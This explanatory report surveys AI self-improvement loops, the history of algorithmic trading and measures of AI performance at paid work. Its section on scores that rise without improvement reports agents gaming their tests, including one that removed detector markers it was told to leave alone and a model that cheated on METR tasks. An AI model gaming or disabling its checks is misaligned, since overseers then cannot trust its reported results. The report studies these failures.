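Much of the improvement was in how the agent spent its budget. The original agent always worked on its best solution so far and put its entire history into every prompt for new ideas. The final version switches between five strategies, and it replaces the full history with a short summary, which makes its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark. When the budget is a fixed amount of money, shorter prompts leave more for further attempts. The final agent also contains at least one useless part, a rule against picking solutions that scored well by luck, which never changed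 a choice.

Those grades are weak evidence on their own, because the outer loop had selected for them. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran the final agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection, and it matched or beat the human-designed agent on all four. One benchmark involved improving a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem that had never come up in the loop. These results are good evidence that the rewrites were useful in general.

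### Training code and recipes

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a language model to edit an algorithm and an automatic evaluator to score the result. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaEvolve's results include hardware-level code and a faster algorithm for multiplying matrices, the operation that makes up most of the computing in a neural network. Such gains can make every later training run cheaper, but Chi and colleagues point out that once a program uses a chip's full capacity, tuning can't make it run any faster on that chip.

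An evaluator can time a program quickly, while a change to a training recipe may take weeks to test. Shi and colleagues at Amazon had agents revise a recipe for post-training, which adapts a model after its general training. They used a version of Nvidia's Nemotron model with 30 billion weights and entered it in a public competition on logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, seven agents tried different changes to the data and settings while an eighth ran the original recipe for comparison. A supervising agent then rewrote the instructions for the next round. The leaderboard score rose from 0.80 to 0.86, close to the best human entry's 0.87, and the system came eighth out of about 4,000.

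Nobody intervened during the four rounds, but people had already prepared working training code, set a fixed evaluation, and written rules that the supervising agent couldn't edit. Every round started again from that original code. The team had first tried specialised agents that built on one another's half-finished work, as people in a research group do, but gave up because unnoticed variation accumulated from stage to stage. In the version that worked, the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and only a log of findings and the search instructions carried over. The result comes from a single campaign, and the final score isn't a fully independent test because the supervising agent could see the leaderboard between rounds.

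AI4AI-Bench tests whether agents can improve the learning algorithm itself. Chi and colleagues gave agents ten research projects, each with a different kind of algorithm. An agent has four hours on one Nvidia chip to change the code and try ideas on a quick test. The finished code then runs from scratch for up to twelve hours, and a hidden evaluator scores the resulting model. On the benchmark's scale, 0 is a useless model, 0.1 matches the project's original algorithm and 1 is a perfect result.

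Across 290 attempts by six AI systems, the average score was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 of the attempts, the system scored worse than the original algorithm. A perfect score is often impossible, so the systems did better than the low averages suggest. On one task, a perfect score would require predicting every next word with certainty. Chi and colleagues have no scores from human experts for comparison.

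Of the 263 agent submissions that Chi and colleagues could classify, 141 changed only how the training run went, for example by making it longer, and 122 changed how the model learns. The second group scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the first. Agents changed how the model learns in 8% of submissions at the lowest setting for reasoning effort and in 64% at the highest. Stronger systems also made such changes more often, so part of the difference in scores may reflect their strength.

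In one puzzle game, several submissions computed the optimal moves and trained models on them instead of using trial-and-error learning. Those models solved every puzzle in the test. On a task to train a model to program, only one of the 29 configurations clearly beat the original algorithm. Agents seem able to make large gains where they can find a shortcut or a missing step, but very small ones where a standard method already works well.

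### Scores that rise without improvement

A loop of this kind works only as well as its test. Suppose an agent proposes 100 rewrites that have no effect, and chance shifts the test scores with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest-scoring rewrite will seem to have gained about 5 points. If the loop keeps it, every later round builds on a change that did nothing. The loop can also keep a harmful change for the same reason.

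A long search also tends to turn up changes that raise the score without doing the task. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine on a different problem, Claude's tendency in long sessions to sometimes write out the results of tools it had never run. They had the scaffold insert special markers whenever the agent really used a tool, so markers in the model's own text meant it was imitating tool use. One agent earned the maximum score by removing the markers, which it had been told to leave alone, so the detector could no longer catch imitated tool use. Such cheating was more common when agents could see the code that checked them.

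A score can mislead even when no agent cheats. In the third round of A-Evolve-Training, the internal score jumped from 0.84 to 0.93 while the leaderboard score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. The agents had greatly improved the model's results on equation puzzles, which looked like its weak spot, but this barely helped on the competition's own questions. For the last round, the supervising agent asked for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score. The internal score fell to 0.89, and the leaderboard score reached its best value. Shi and colleagues regard this reversal as a discovery by the system, which is fair, but the system could make it only because people had supplied a second measure and a rule that it took priority over the first.

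*EvoTrainer* (2026) lets an AI system revise its diagnostics along with its training recipe. The paper reports a gain of 4.39 points over a human-engineered baseline on software engineering tasks. Revising the diagnostics helps if the old ones miss something important, but it also gives the system an easy way to raise its score unless the final score comes from a separate test that it can't edit.

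AIDE² hides the scores that count, which seems to have reduced reward hacking, meaning raising a measured score without achieving its purpose. Srikanth and colleagues tested for this on a separate set of 38 cases by checking whether code that ran faster in an isolated test also ran faster in real use. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, though the loop had never selected for less reward hacking. The final agent also patched a faulty scoring script that crashed whenever a single test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues note that it could have exploited the evaluation instead. But an agent that can repair its own test can presumably also weaken it.

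### Does a better agent make a better improver?

Improvement compounds only if the new system is better than the old one at producing further improvements. To compare the two fairly, researchers would give both the same agent to improve, the same budget and the same test, and then see which produces the better successor.

Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call the ignition test, in which two improvers worked separately on an agent from halfway through the AIDE² run. One improver was that same agent, and the other was the human-designed agent that had driven the original run. Each made three attempts of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the agent improving itself and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The agent improving itself came close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-designed one, which could mean that it works faster. The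 researchers consider the result inconclusive because each improver made only three attempts.

*Hyperagents* offers somewhat better evidence that the skill of improving can itself improve. It took systems that had developed on paper reviews and robot rewards, and had them produce agents for grading Olympiad mathematics solutions. The transferred systems did this well, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes changes rather than the part that does tasks. The 11-point gap in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment supports the same conclusion. Neither result shows self-accelerating improvement, and *Hyperagents* explicitly says that its own does not. Wu and colleagues' survey of the field finds that existing systems keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but that no study establishes improvement that reliably accelerates.

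Even if all these gains are real, they may not lead to open-ended improvement. Most of the experiments use a fixed set of tasks and a fixed underlying model, so the systems may run out of easy changes. The gains on unseen tasks suggest that the systems didn't merely fit themselves to their tests, but they don't show that later rewrites would help as much as the first ones.

According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), an agent's self-revision should level off if the set of changes it can make stays the same, and can keep accelerating only if that set grows. The paper suggests that a better scaffold might expand the set even with the same model. This hypothesis is untested, but if it is right, an agent could become much more capable between safety assessments, because current safety frameworks schedule those around the training of new models.

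Even a clear win in the ignition test would cover only one generation, and the difficulty of finding further improvements could grow faster than the agents' ability to find them. To check, researchers would have to repeat the comparison over several generations, with enough runs to separate real gains from luck. Srikanth and colleagues say that even one decisive comparison would be prohibitively expensive for them. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's cost of $22,000 a run, ten runs on each side would cost $440,000 per generation, a lot for a university group but not for a large AI company.

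## What does algorithmic trading show?

Few kinds of mental labour have been automated as heavily and for as long as trading. Trading firms also have plenty of money to spend on better software and a clear measure of success, since every trade makes or loses money. If automated mental labour tends to outpace people, trading is a natural place to look for early signs. CGP Grey also uses trading as his example of bots that taught themselves a skill.

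### What trading software does

An execution algorithm carries out a decision that somebody has already made. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 500,000 shares. A single order of that size would push the price down, so the algorithm splits the sale into hundreds of small orders and spreads them over the day and across several exchanges. Human brokers used to do this by judgement. The algorithm's rule can be simple, such as never selling more than a tenth of the shares traded in any period.

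A market-making algorithm offers to buy and sell the same share all day. It might offer to buy at $20.00 and sell at $20.02, earning 2 cents whenever it buys from one investor and sells to another. This gap, called the spread, is part of what investors pay to trade immediately. The algorithm loses money when it trades with somebody who knows more, or when news moves the price before it can change its quotes.

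A return-prediction model forecasts which shares will do better than others over the next minute, month or year. It comes closer than any other trading software to doing the work of an analyst or fund manager. If the model is learned, training adjusts its weights until its forecasts fit past data, such as prices, company accounts and news. A person or another program uses the forecasts to decide how much to buy, and an execution algorithm often does the buying.

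### How much of trading is automated?

The share of trading that counts as algorithmic depends on the definition. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, uses a very broad one. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading is algorithmic if a computer determines even one parameter of the order, such as its price or timing, whether or not a person intervenes. Most professional trading would probably meet this definition.

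Estimates for high-frequency trading, in which firms use very fast computers to trade many times a day, are lower and mostly old. WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* reports on ESMA's study of 100 European stocks in May 2013. High-frequency trading made up 24% of the value traded when ESMA counted only specialist firms, and 43% when it counted every firm that traded a given stock that way. Its share of orders was higher, at 58% and 76% respectively, because fast traders send many orders that never lead to a trade. An undated WatersTechnology article, *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*, puts the US share at just over half of trading volume.

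Coalition Greenwich, which surveys trading desks, reports that desks trading for fund managers and other institutional investors ran nearly 40% of their share trading through algorithms going into 2026. Algorithms may also handle some of the rest, since a broker who receives an order by telephone may use one to fill it.

*Retail Trading Insights*, by the US exchange operator MEMX, estimates that small investors account for 30% to 37% of daily US share volume. They choose what to buy, but algorithmic trading firms increasingly handle their orders, according to the rating agency Moody's, as reported in Investment Executive. A trade can therefore have a person on one side and a machine on the other, which further complicates the count. Grey's claim was about how often machines decide what to own, which none of these figures measures.

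India has unusually good data on who profits from trading. Its market regulator, SEBI, studies trading in equity derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on share prices. In the year to March 2026, algorithmic traders made 99% of the profits earned by foreign investors and by firms trading their own money, according to Outlook Money. Business Today (2026) reports that 87.7% of individual traders lost money that year.

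Algorithmic traders' higher profits may not come entirely from their algorithms, because large firms are more likely to use algorithms and also have more capital, better data and lower costs. A forum summary of SEBI's previous study, *SEBI's latest analysis of profits & losses in the equity derivatives segment*, shows that 347 of 626 firms trading their own money used algorithms, and that algorithmic traders made 96% of that group's profits. Without knowing how large the other 279 firms were, we can't tell how much of the difference in profits came from the algorithms.

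### Cheaper trading

The best evidence that automation improved trading comes from a change at the New York Stock Exchange in early 2003. Until then, the floor specialists who oversaw trading in particular stocks updated the published quotes by hand. The exchange began updating them automatically whenever its list of waiting orders changed, which gave algorithms faster information.

The exchange made the switch gradually, a group of stocks at a time. Algorithms may prefer stocks that are already cheap to trade, so a correlation between algorithmic trading and low trading costs wouldn't show which caused the other. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) separates cause from effect by using the timing of the switch, which increased algorithmic trading on a schedule that didn't depend on how cheap a stock was to trade.

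Spreads narrowed, particularly for large stocks, and market makers lost less to better-informed traders. Quotes also became more informative, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011). These are absolute gains, because an investor who pays a narrower spread is better off even if everybody else pays it too.

### Speed races

Much of the later investment in speed seems to have produced relative gains, which disappear once rivals catch up. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied a futures contract and a fund that both track the S&P 500 share index. Their prices move together over longer periods but not over a millisecond. When the future rises first, a fast trader can sell it and buy the fund before the fund's price catches up.

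Such opportunities lasted a median of 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to the Richmond Fed. Traders closed the gap about 14 times faster, but the profit from each opportunity stayed constant. The profit goes to whoever is first, so a firm has to keep spending on speed to have a chance at it, however fast everyone already is.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured these races directly in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*. Ordinary market data show only the winner, so the researchers obtained the messages that firms had sent to the London Stock Exchange, including the losers' failed attempts to trade or cancel. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, they had 2.2 billion messages, covering every stock in the FTSE 350 index over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

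A FTSE 100 stock had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they accounted for about 20% of trading volume. The average race was worth only about half a tick (a tick is the smallest possible price change). The researchers estimate that races act like a tax of roughly 0.5 basis points on trading, or £5 on a £100,000 trade. About $5 billion a year is at stake across the world's stock markets.

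They also estimate that a market design without such races would cut the cost of liquidity (the cost of trading promptly) by 17%. This is compatible with the New York result because automation made trading cheaper, even though races between automated traders limited the savings.

Budish and his co-authors propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and matches them all at one price. Being a few millionths of a second faster then rarely matters, so traders have to compete on price. According to Finance Magnates' *ESMA Reviews EU Equity Trading Shifts as Liquidity Remains Stable*, some European trading moved from continuous markets to such auctions between 2022 and 2025, though much else changed in those years.

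Enormous gains in trading speed can therefore be worth very little to anyone except the competing firms. A pension saver gains almost nothing when a price becomes correct 90 milliseconds sooner. In AI research, by contrast, if every laboratory adopts a method that halves the computing needed for training, none gains a lead, but all can train better models. Trading firms' experience with speed is a poor guide to gains of this kind.

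### Why an edge wears away

Better analysis has a different limit, which the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described in 1980. If prices already reflected all useful information, nobody could profit by gathering it, so nobody would pay to gather it, and prices would stop reflecting it. Prices must therefore stay slightly wrong, by just enough to repay the people who correct them.

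A made-up example shows how cheaper mental labour can reduce trading firms' combined earnings. Suppose a firm that is alone in using some signal earns $20 million a year from it. If n firms use it, each earns $20 million divided by n², because they share the gain and their trading also shrinks it. If the analysis costs each firm $1 million a year, four firms will use the signal and earn $1.25 million each. A fifth would bring earnings down to $0.8 million each, which wouldn't cover the cost. If software cuts the cost to $200,000, ten firms can use the signal, each earning just enough to cover it. Prices are then more accurate than before, but the firms' combined earnings have fallen from $5 million to $2 million.

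In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) took 97 variables that published studies had found to predict share returns, and tracked how portfolios based on them did later. Compared with the original studies, returns were on average 26% lower in the period between the end of a study's data and its publication, and 58% lower after publication.

The 26% drop is an upper limit on how much of the original result was luck. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 points to investors who learned of the variable from the research and traded on it. According to McLean in Fortune (2012), this trading moves prices closer to what the shares are worth, which makes the strategy less profitable. More of the return remained in stocks that are risky or expensive to trade, where wrong prices are harder to exploit.

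Trading profits are a bad measure of how good trading software has become. A model could improve every year and earn the same amount or less, because its rivals improve too. But most mental labour stays just as useful when competitors improve. A good translation of a novel is as useful to its readers when every other publisher has a good translator, even if the translators earn less.

### Mistakes at machine speed

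In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell abruptly and recovered the same day. A large automated program was selling E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500. According to Benefits Canada, a broker's execution algorithm kept the sales to an average of 9% of trading volume, which normally limits their effect on the price.

That rule works only if high volume means there are plenty of willing buyers. If 100,000 contracts change hands, the algorithm sells about 9,000. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth among themselves until volume reaches 200,000, it sells about 18,000, although nobody new wants to hold them. A human broker could make the same mistake, but would have more time to notice it.

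In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) used records of every E-mini transaction on the day of the crash and the three days before. They found that high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell. An earlier draft of the paper concludes that these traders didn't cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others. Software that trades the same way during a crash may be working as designed, but its designers may not have planned for a crash.

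Knight Capital's loss two years later began with ordinary human carelessness. Knight was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US markets regulator, gives a detailed account:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a piece of its order-routing code but left it on its servers. In 2005, it moved the part that counted how many shares had already traded, and didn't retest the old code.
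2. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the old code's on-switch. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
3. On the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, since the messages weren't designed as alerts.
4. When trading began, the eighth server ran the old code. It kept sending orders without counting those already filled.
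5. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. The old code then ran on those as well.

In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's trading system turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades totalling 397 million shares. The company lost over $460 million.

Senior staff at Knight saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool couldn't stop orders, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when volume was high. One account had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to any system that could enforce it. A person checking the router at human speed could do little once it went wrong, so the firm needed other software to check and stop it.

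### Traders that teach themselves

Knight's router followed instructions that programmers had written, even if nobody remembered writing them. Newer trading algorithms use reinforcement learning to work out their own strategies from profits and losses. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several of these algorithms trade against each other.

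Their algorithms use Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how good each action seems in each situation. After every trade, the algorithm updates one cell:

New value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + ρ × best value in the next situation)

Here α sets how much the latest result counts, and ρ sets how much future profits count. With α at 0.1 and ρ at 0.95, an old value of 50, a profit of 10 and a best next value of 60 give a new value of 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (10 + 0.95 × 60) = 51.7. The algorithm usually picks the action with the highest value. To keep exploring, it sometimes picks at random, but less and less often.

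In the basic setup, two such algorithms trade in the same market for many rounds. Each round has a new asset, and both algorithms are told its true value. Other simulated traders buy and sell at random or respond only to the price, and a market maker sets the price. If the two algorithms compete hard, they trade heavily on their information and push the price towards the true value. They would earn more if both held back, as a cartel would, but either could then gain by trading more while the other held back. In a wide range of simulated markets, both learned to hold back without communicating or being instructed to cooperate.

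This happened in two ways. In the first, there was little random trading and plenty of investors responded only to price, so the price showed whether someone had traded heavily. The algorithms learned to trade lightly after a moderate price movement and heavily after a large one, so trading heavily brought on a period of tougher competition. Dou and his co-authors call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

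When there was a lot of random trading, the algorithms traded cautiously because they had learned to undervalue heavy trading. An algorithm that traded heavily and was unlucky took a large loss, lowered its estimate of heavy trading and rarely tried it again, so the estimate stayed too low. An algorithm that was lucky kept trading heavily until further results corrected its estimate. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity", and it was profitable because both algorithms made the same mistake.

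In both cases, prices became less accurate and the market less liquid. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement. That matters for the law, but other investors get the same worse prices whatever we call it. A more serious limitation is that these are simulations with very simple learners, and real markets have many more kinds of trader.

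These algorithms learn from profit, and their profit rose while they got worse at moving prices towards the true value, which is the useful part of an informed trader's work. They learned without being redesigned, because the researchers fixed the learning rule, the available actions and the schedule for exploring, and the algorithms changed only the numbers in their tables.

Firms already use self-learning trading algorithms to some extent. According to Dou and colleagues, the SEC has approved an order type at the Nasdaq exchange that relies on reinforcement learning, and hedge funds often train such algorithms in simulated markets before using them in real ones. Learning in a live market is slow, and the experiments cost real money.

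Language models can read company reports and news, which gives them much more to trade on, but it is hard to tell whether they trade well. A model that has read about 2024 in its training data may remember which shares rose that year, so a test on 2024 prices partly measures memory. A fair test has to use prices from after the training data end, and results from a few months are mostly noise. Suppose a fund run by a model beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 15 points. It would take about 36 years to tell this from luck with 95% confidence, and the model would be obsolete long before then. Market-making software makes thousands of trades a day, so its developers find out much sooner whether a change helped. If anyone can rent the same model, Grossman and Stiglitz's argument suggests that any edge it has won't last.

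### Who improved the software?

Grey was probably wrong to say in 2014 that the market was mostly bots that had taught themselves to trade, although some firms did use learned models to predict returns. Dou and colleagues describe traditional algorithmic trading as following fixed rules written by people, and the growing use of self-learning algorithms as recent.

Algorithmic trading supports the weaker conclusion that software can overtake people at mental labour without improving itself. Trading software overtook people in speed and in the number of orders handled, and it also made trading large New York stocks cheaper. People achieved this by writing better programs, buying faster machines and changing exchange rules.

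Algorithmic trading offers much less evidence for or against the feedback argument. An algorithm that gets better at trading doesn't get better at writing trading algorithms. Its profits can help a firm hire more engineers and buy faster computers, but competition limits this feedback. Decades of automated trading without runaway improvement are therefore only weak evidence against runaway improvement in software that can program.

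The best-known claim about lost trading-floor jobs comes from MIT Technology Review, which reported in 2017 that Goldman Sachs's US cash equities desk in New York had gone from 600 traders in 2000 to two. The same report mentions 200 computer engineers who supported the trading programs. Counting them, the desk shrank by about two-thirds. The figures cover only one desk at one bank, and they don't separate the effect of automation from other changes in those years.

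The people who remain in trading firms do much of the work that went wrong at Knight. They decide what the software should do, test it, install it, limit how much it can lose and switch it off when it malfunctions. Fund managers' traders also choose between brokers' algorithms, but software has started to do some of this. In the Coalition Greenwich survey, 36% of desks used an "algo wheel", a program that assigns orders to brokers' algorithms, up from 32% a year earlier.

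## How does AI now compare with people at paid mental work?

Trading profits show fairly quickly whether market-making software worked, but most paid mental work has no such measure. Researchers have to construct one, and their results depend heavily on how they do it. In one set of tests, the best models complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two working days. By one estimate, models doing everyday work at two AI companies reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 15 minutes or less.

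### From timed people to a time horizon

The two-day figure comes from METR, whose *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Models soon get nearly everything right on an ordinary benchmark, and scores on its harder replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. Human time puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, so one chart can cover models from several years.

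METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks that a program can score. Most are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates.
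3. An agent built on the model attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

One of the longer tasks is to write code that processes payments from different time zones and in different currencies without counting any twice. Experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

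OpenAI's GPT-5 is a convenient example of how to read the curve. When it came out in August 2025, its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and only 25 minutes at 80%, according to a forum post by tdko. Those two points are enough to reconstruct the curve, with t as the length of the task in minutes:

Chance of success ÷ chance of failure = (137 ÷ t)^0.81

GPT-5 has about a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a little over a 25% chance of completing an eight-hour task. If the curve relating task length to success holds for very short tasks, GPT-5 would reach 95% only on tasks of under four minutes.

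A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the agent is usually several times faster on tasks it completes. Its chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The series and where it breaks down

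The table uses figures from METR's chart, as given in Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and ends with METR's May 2026 addition.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | The model behind the original ChatGPT | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
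| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

GPT-5's value is higher here because METR re-estimated it on a larger set of tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the doubling time at seven months since 2019, though it may have shortened to four months in 2024.

METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. METR needs many tasks that a model fails in order to estimate the point where it succeeds half the time. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, even though METR (2026) had raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, has called the measurement "extremely noisy".

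Cheating makes the problem worse. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the individual values. METR's method treats each task's human time as exact and ignores people who tried and failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis in several ways. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The paper couldn't test whether more skilled people had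 attempted the harder tasks, which could affect the trend itself.

Equal steps on the chart may not be equally hard, however. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argue that how long people take is a flawed measure of a task's difficulty. For example, copying a thousand addresses takes a person hours but a program almost no time. METR excludes long tasks that split easily into short ones, as this one does, but the general concern has some statistical support. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to the 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold gains. Some of the rapid early progress on the chart probably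 reflects this easier range.

### The same models at the office

METR's 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview is about four hours, a quarter or less of its 50% horizon. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares such figures with data from inside AI companies, where staff give agents whatever work they have. At 80% success, the agents could manage tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment by Naam for impossible requests and faulty tools.

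Much of this gap arises because the professionals METR timed were new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer. An expert who knows the project might need only a tenth of the time, so a job that counts as two hours in METR's tests might take that expert 12 minutes. Naam accepts this but points out that his gaps are larger than tenfold. He estimates that forecasts based on METR's chart give the newest models 80% horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

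The other main difference is that real tasks are messier. METR found that agents did worse on the messier of its own tasks, and that their performance fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of a program checking it. An agent can write code that passes every automatic test but is hard to maintain.

Success also varies widely between tasks in the same company. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for running models, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's November figures. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If staff hand over harder work once easier work succeeds, the success rate can stay flat while the agents get much better. Workplace success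 rates are therefore a poor measure of progress, though they still show how far people can rely on an agent today.

### Judging the finished work

Other researchers have people judge the AI's work instead of measuring time. Two such tests, published within weeks of each other in autumn 2025, produced very different results.

OpenAI's GDPval tests AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and accountancy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a care plan, and supplied the relevant files. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a human's work with a model's, without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI was reporting a figure of about 71% for its own GPT-5.2.

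The Remote Labor Index, from the data company Scale AI and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the whole job, such as an animation, an architectural plan or a small game. Evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index launched, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects.

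Both results can be right. Half of the freelance projects had taken people more than 11 hours, and many involved video, sound or 3D models, which language models handled badly at the time, whereas most GDPval products are documents, spreadsheets or slides. A project also fails as a whole if one necessary part is missing. If a job has ten parts and an agent gets each right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right about 11% of the time. The same agent would score 80% on a test that marked each part separately.

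Neither launch result is a good guide to the models of late 2026, but models still fall short in newer tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two in the title, which lead its index of general capability.

METR has moved in this direction too. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks to the suite, along with some that call for judgement. One of these was to design a new test for AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. The models also did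 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But staff rated the newest models' attempts at test design "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Training by reward may explain part of this pattern. It works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, where models have improved most. It is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes months to show.

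### Is half the time good enough?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI, wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* after the Claude Mythos result caused alarm in May 2026. He argued that the key problem with generative AI has always been reliability, which a chart of 50% success doesn't address. The models had nearly exhausted METR's tasks only at that level, and they had plenty of room to improve at 80% and more at 95%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because doing so would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

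A 50% success rate may be worth paying for if a firm can check an agent's work before using it, though he is right that nobody would employ an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. Suppose a task takes a person two hours at $80 an hour, or $160. An agent's attempt costs $10, a person can check it in 15 minutes for $20, and if it is wrong the person does the task from scratch. The average cost is $10 + $20 + half of $160, or $110, which saves nearly a third. If checking takes 90 minutes, the average cost rises to $210, which is more than the $160 the firm would pay without the agent.

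Repeated attempts help GPT-5 less than its 50% average success rate on two-hour tasks suggests. If it had a 50% chance on every task, four attempts would produce at least one success 94% of the time. But it did much better on some tasks than on others. If it always succeeds on a third of tasks, never on another third, and half the time on the rest, four attempts raise the share it completes at least once from 50% to about 65%, and further attempts can't raise it above 67%.

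The 80% horizon has grown at about the same rate as the 50% horizon, so reliability is improving too. GPT-5's two horizons were about two and a half doublings apart. If horizons double every four months, then in about ten months models will complete 80% of tasks of the length at which they now complete 50%. It is unknown whether the 99% horizon is growing at the same rate, and 99% is the level that matters for work such as checking drug doses.

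### What the tests leave out

Test designers choose tasks with a clear goal so that they can score them fairly. At work, finding out what the goal should be is often part of the job. A client who asks an accountant to "sort out the books" may need a tax return, a loan application or a warning that the business is failing, and the accountant has to work out which.

METR's comparison also leaves out context. The professionals it timed were new to the project, as the agents were, so the comparison is fair for newcomers. But a firm that considers replacing an employee of ten years has to compare the agent with someone who remembers why the last system failed and which customer always pays late. An agent can read about these things only if somebody has written them down.

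Mistakes also have unusually mild consequences in METR's tests. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences from real work that METR itself acknowledges. Few of the tasks penalise errors or require careful use of a limited resource, and none involves working with or against anyone else. An agent that deletes the wrong file in a test fails one run, but at a company the same mistake may lose a customer, and a person has to explain what happened and fix it. Clients pay professionals partly to take this kind of responsibility, which success rates don't measure.

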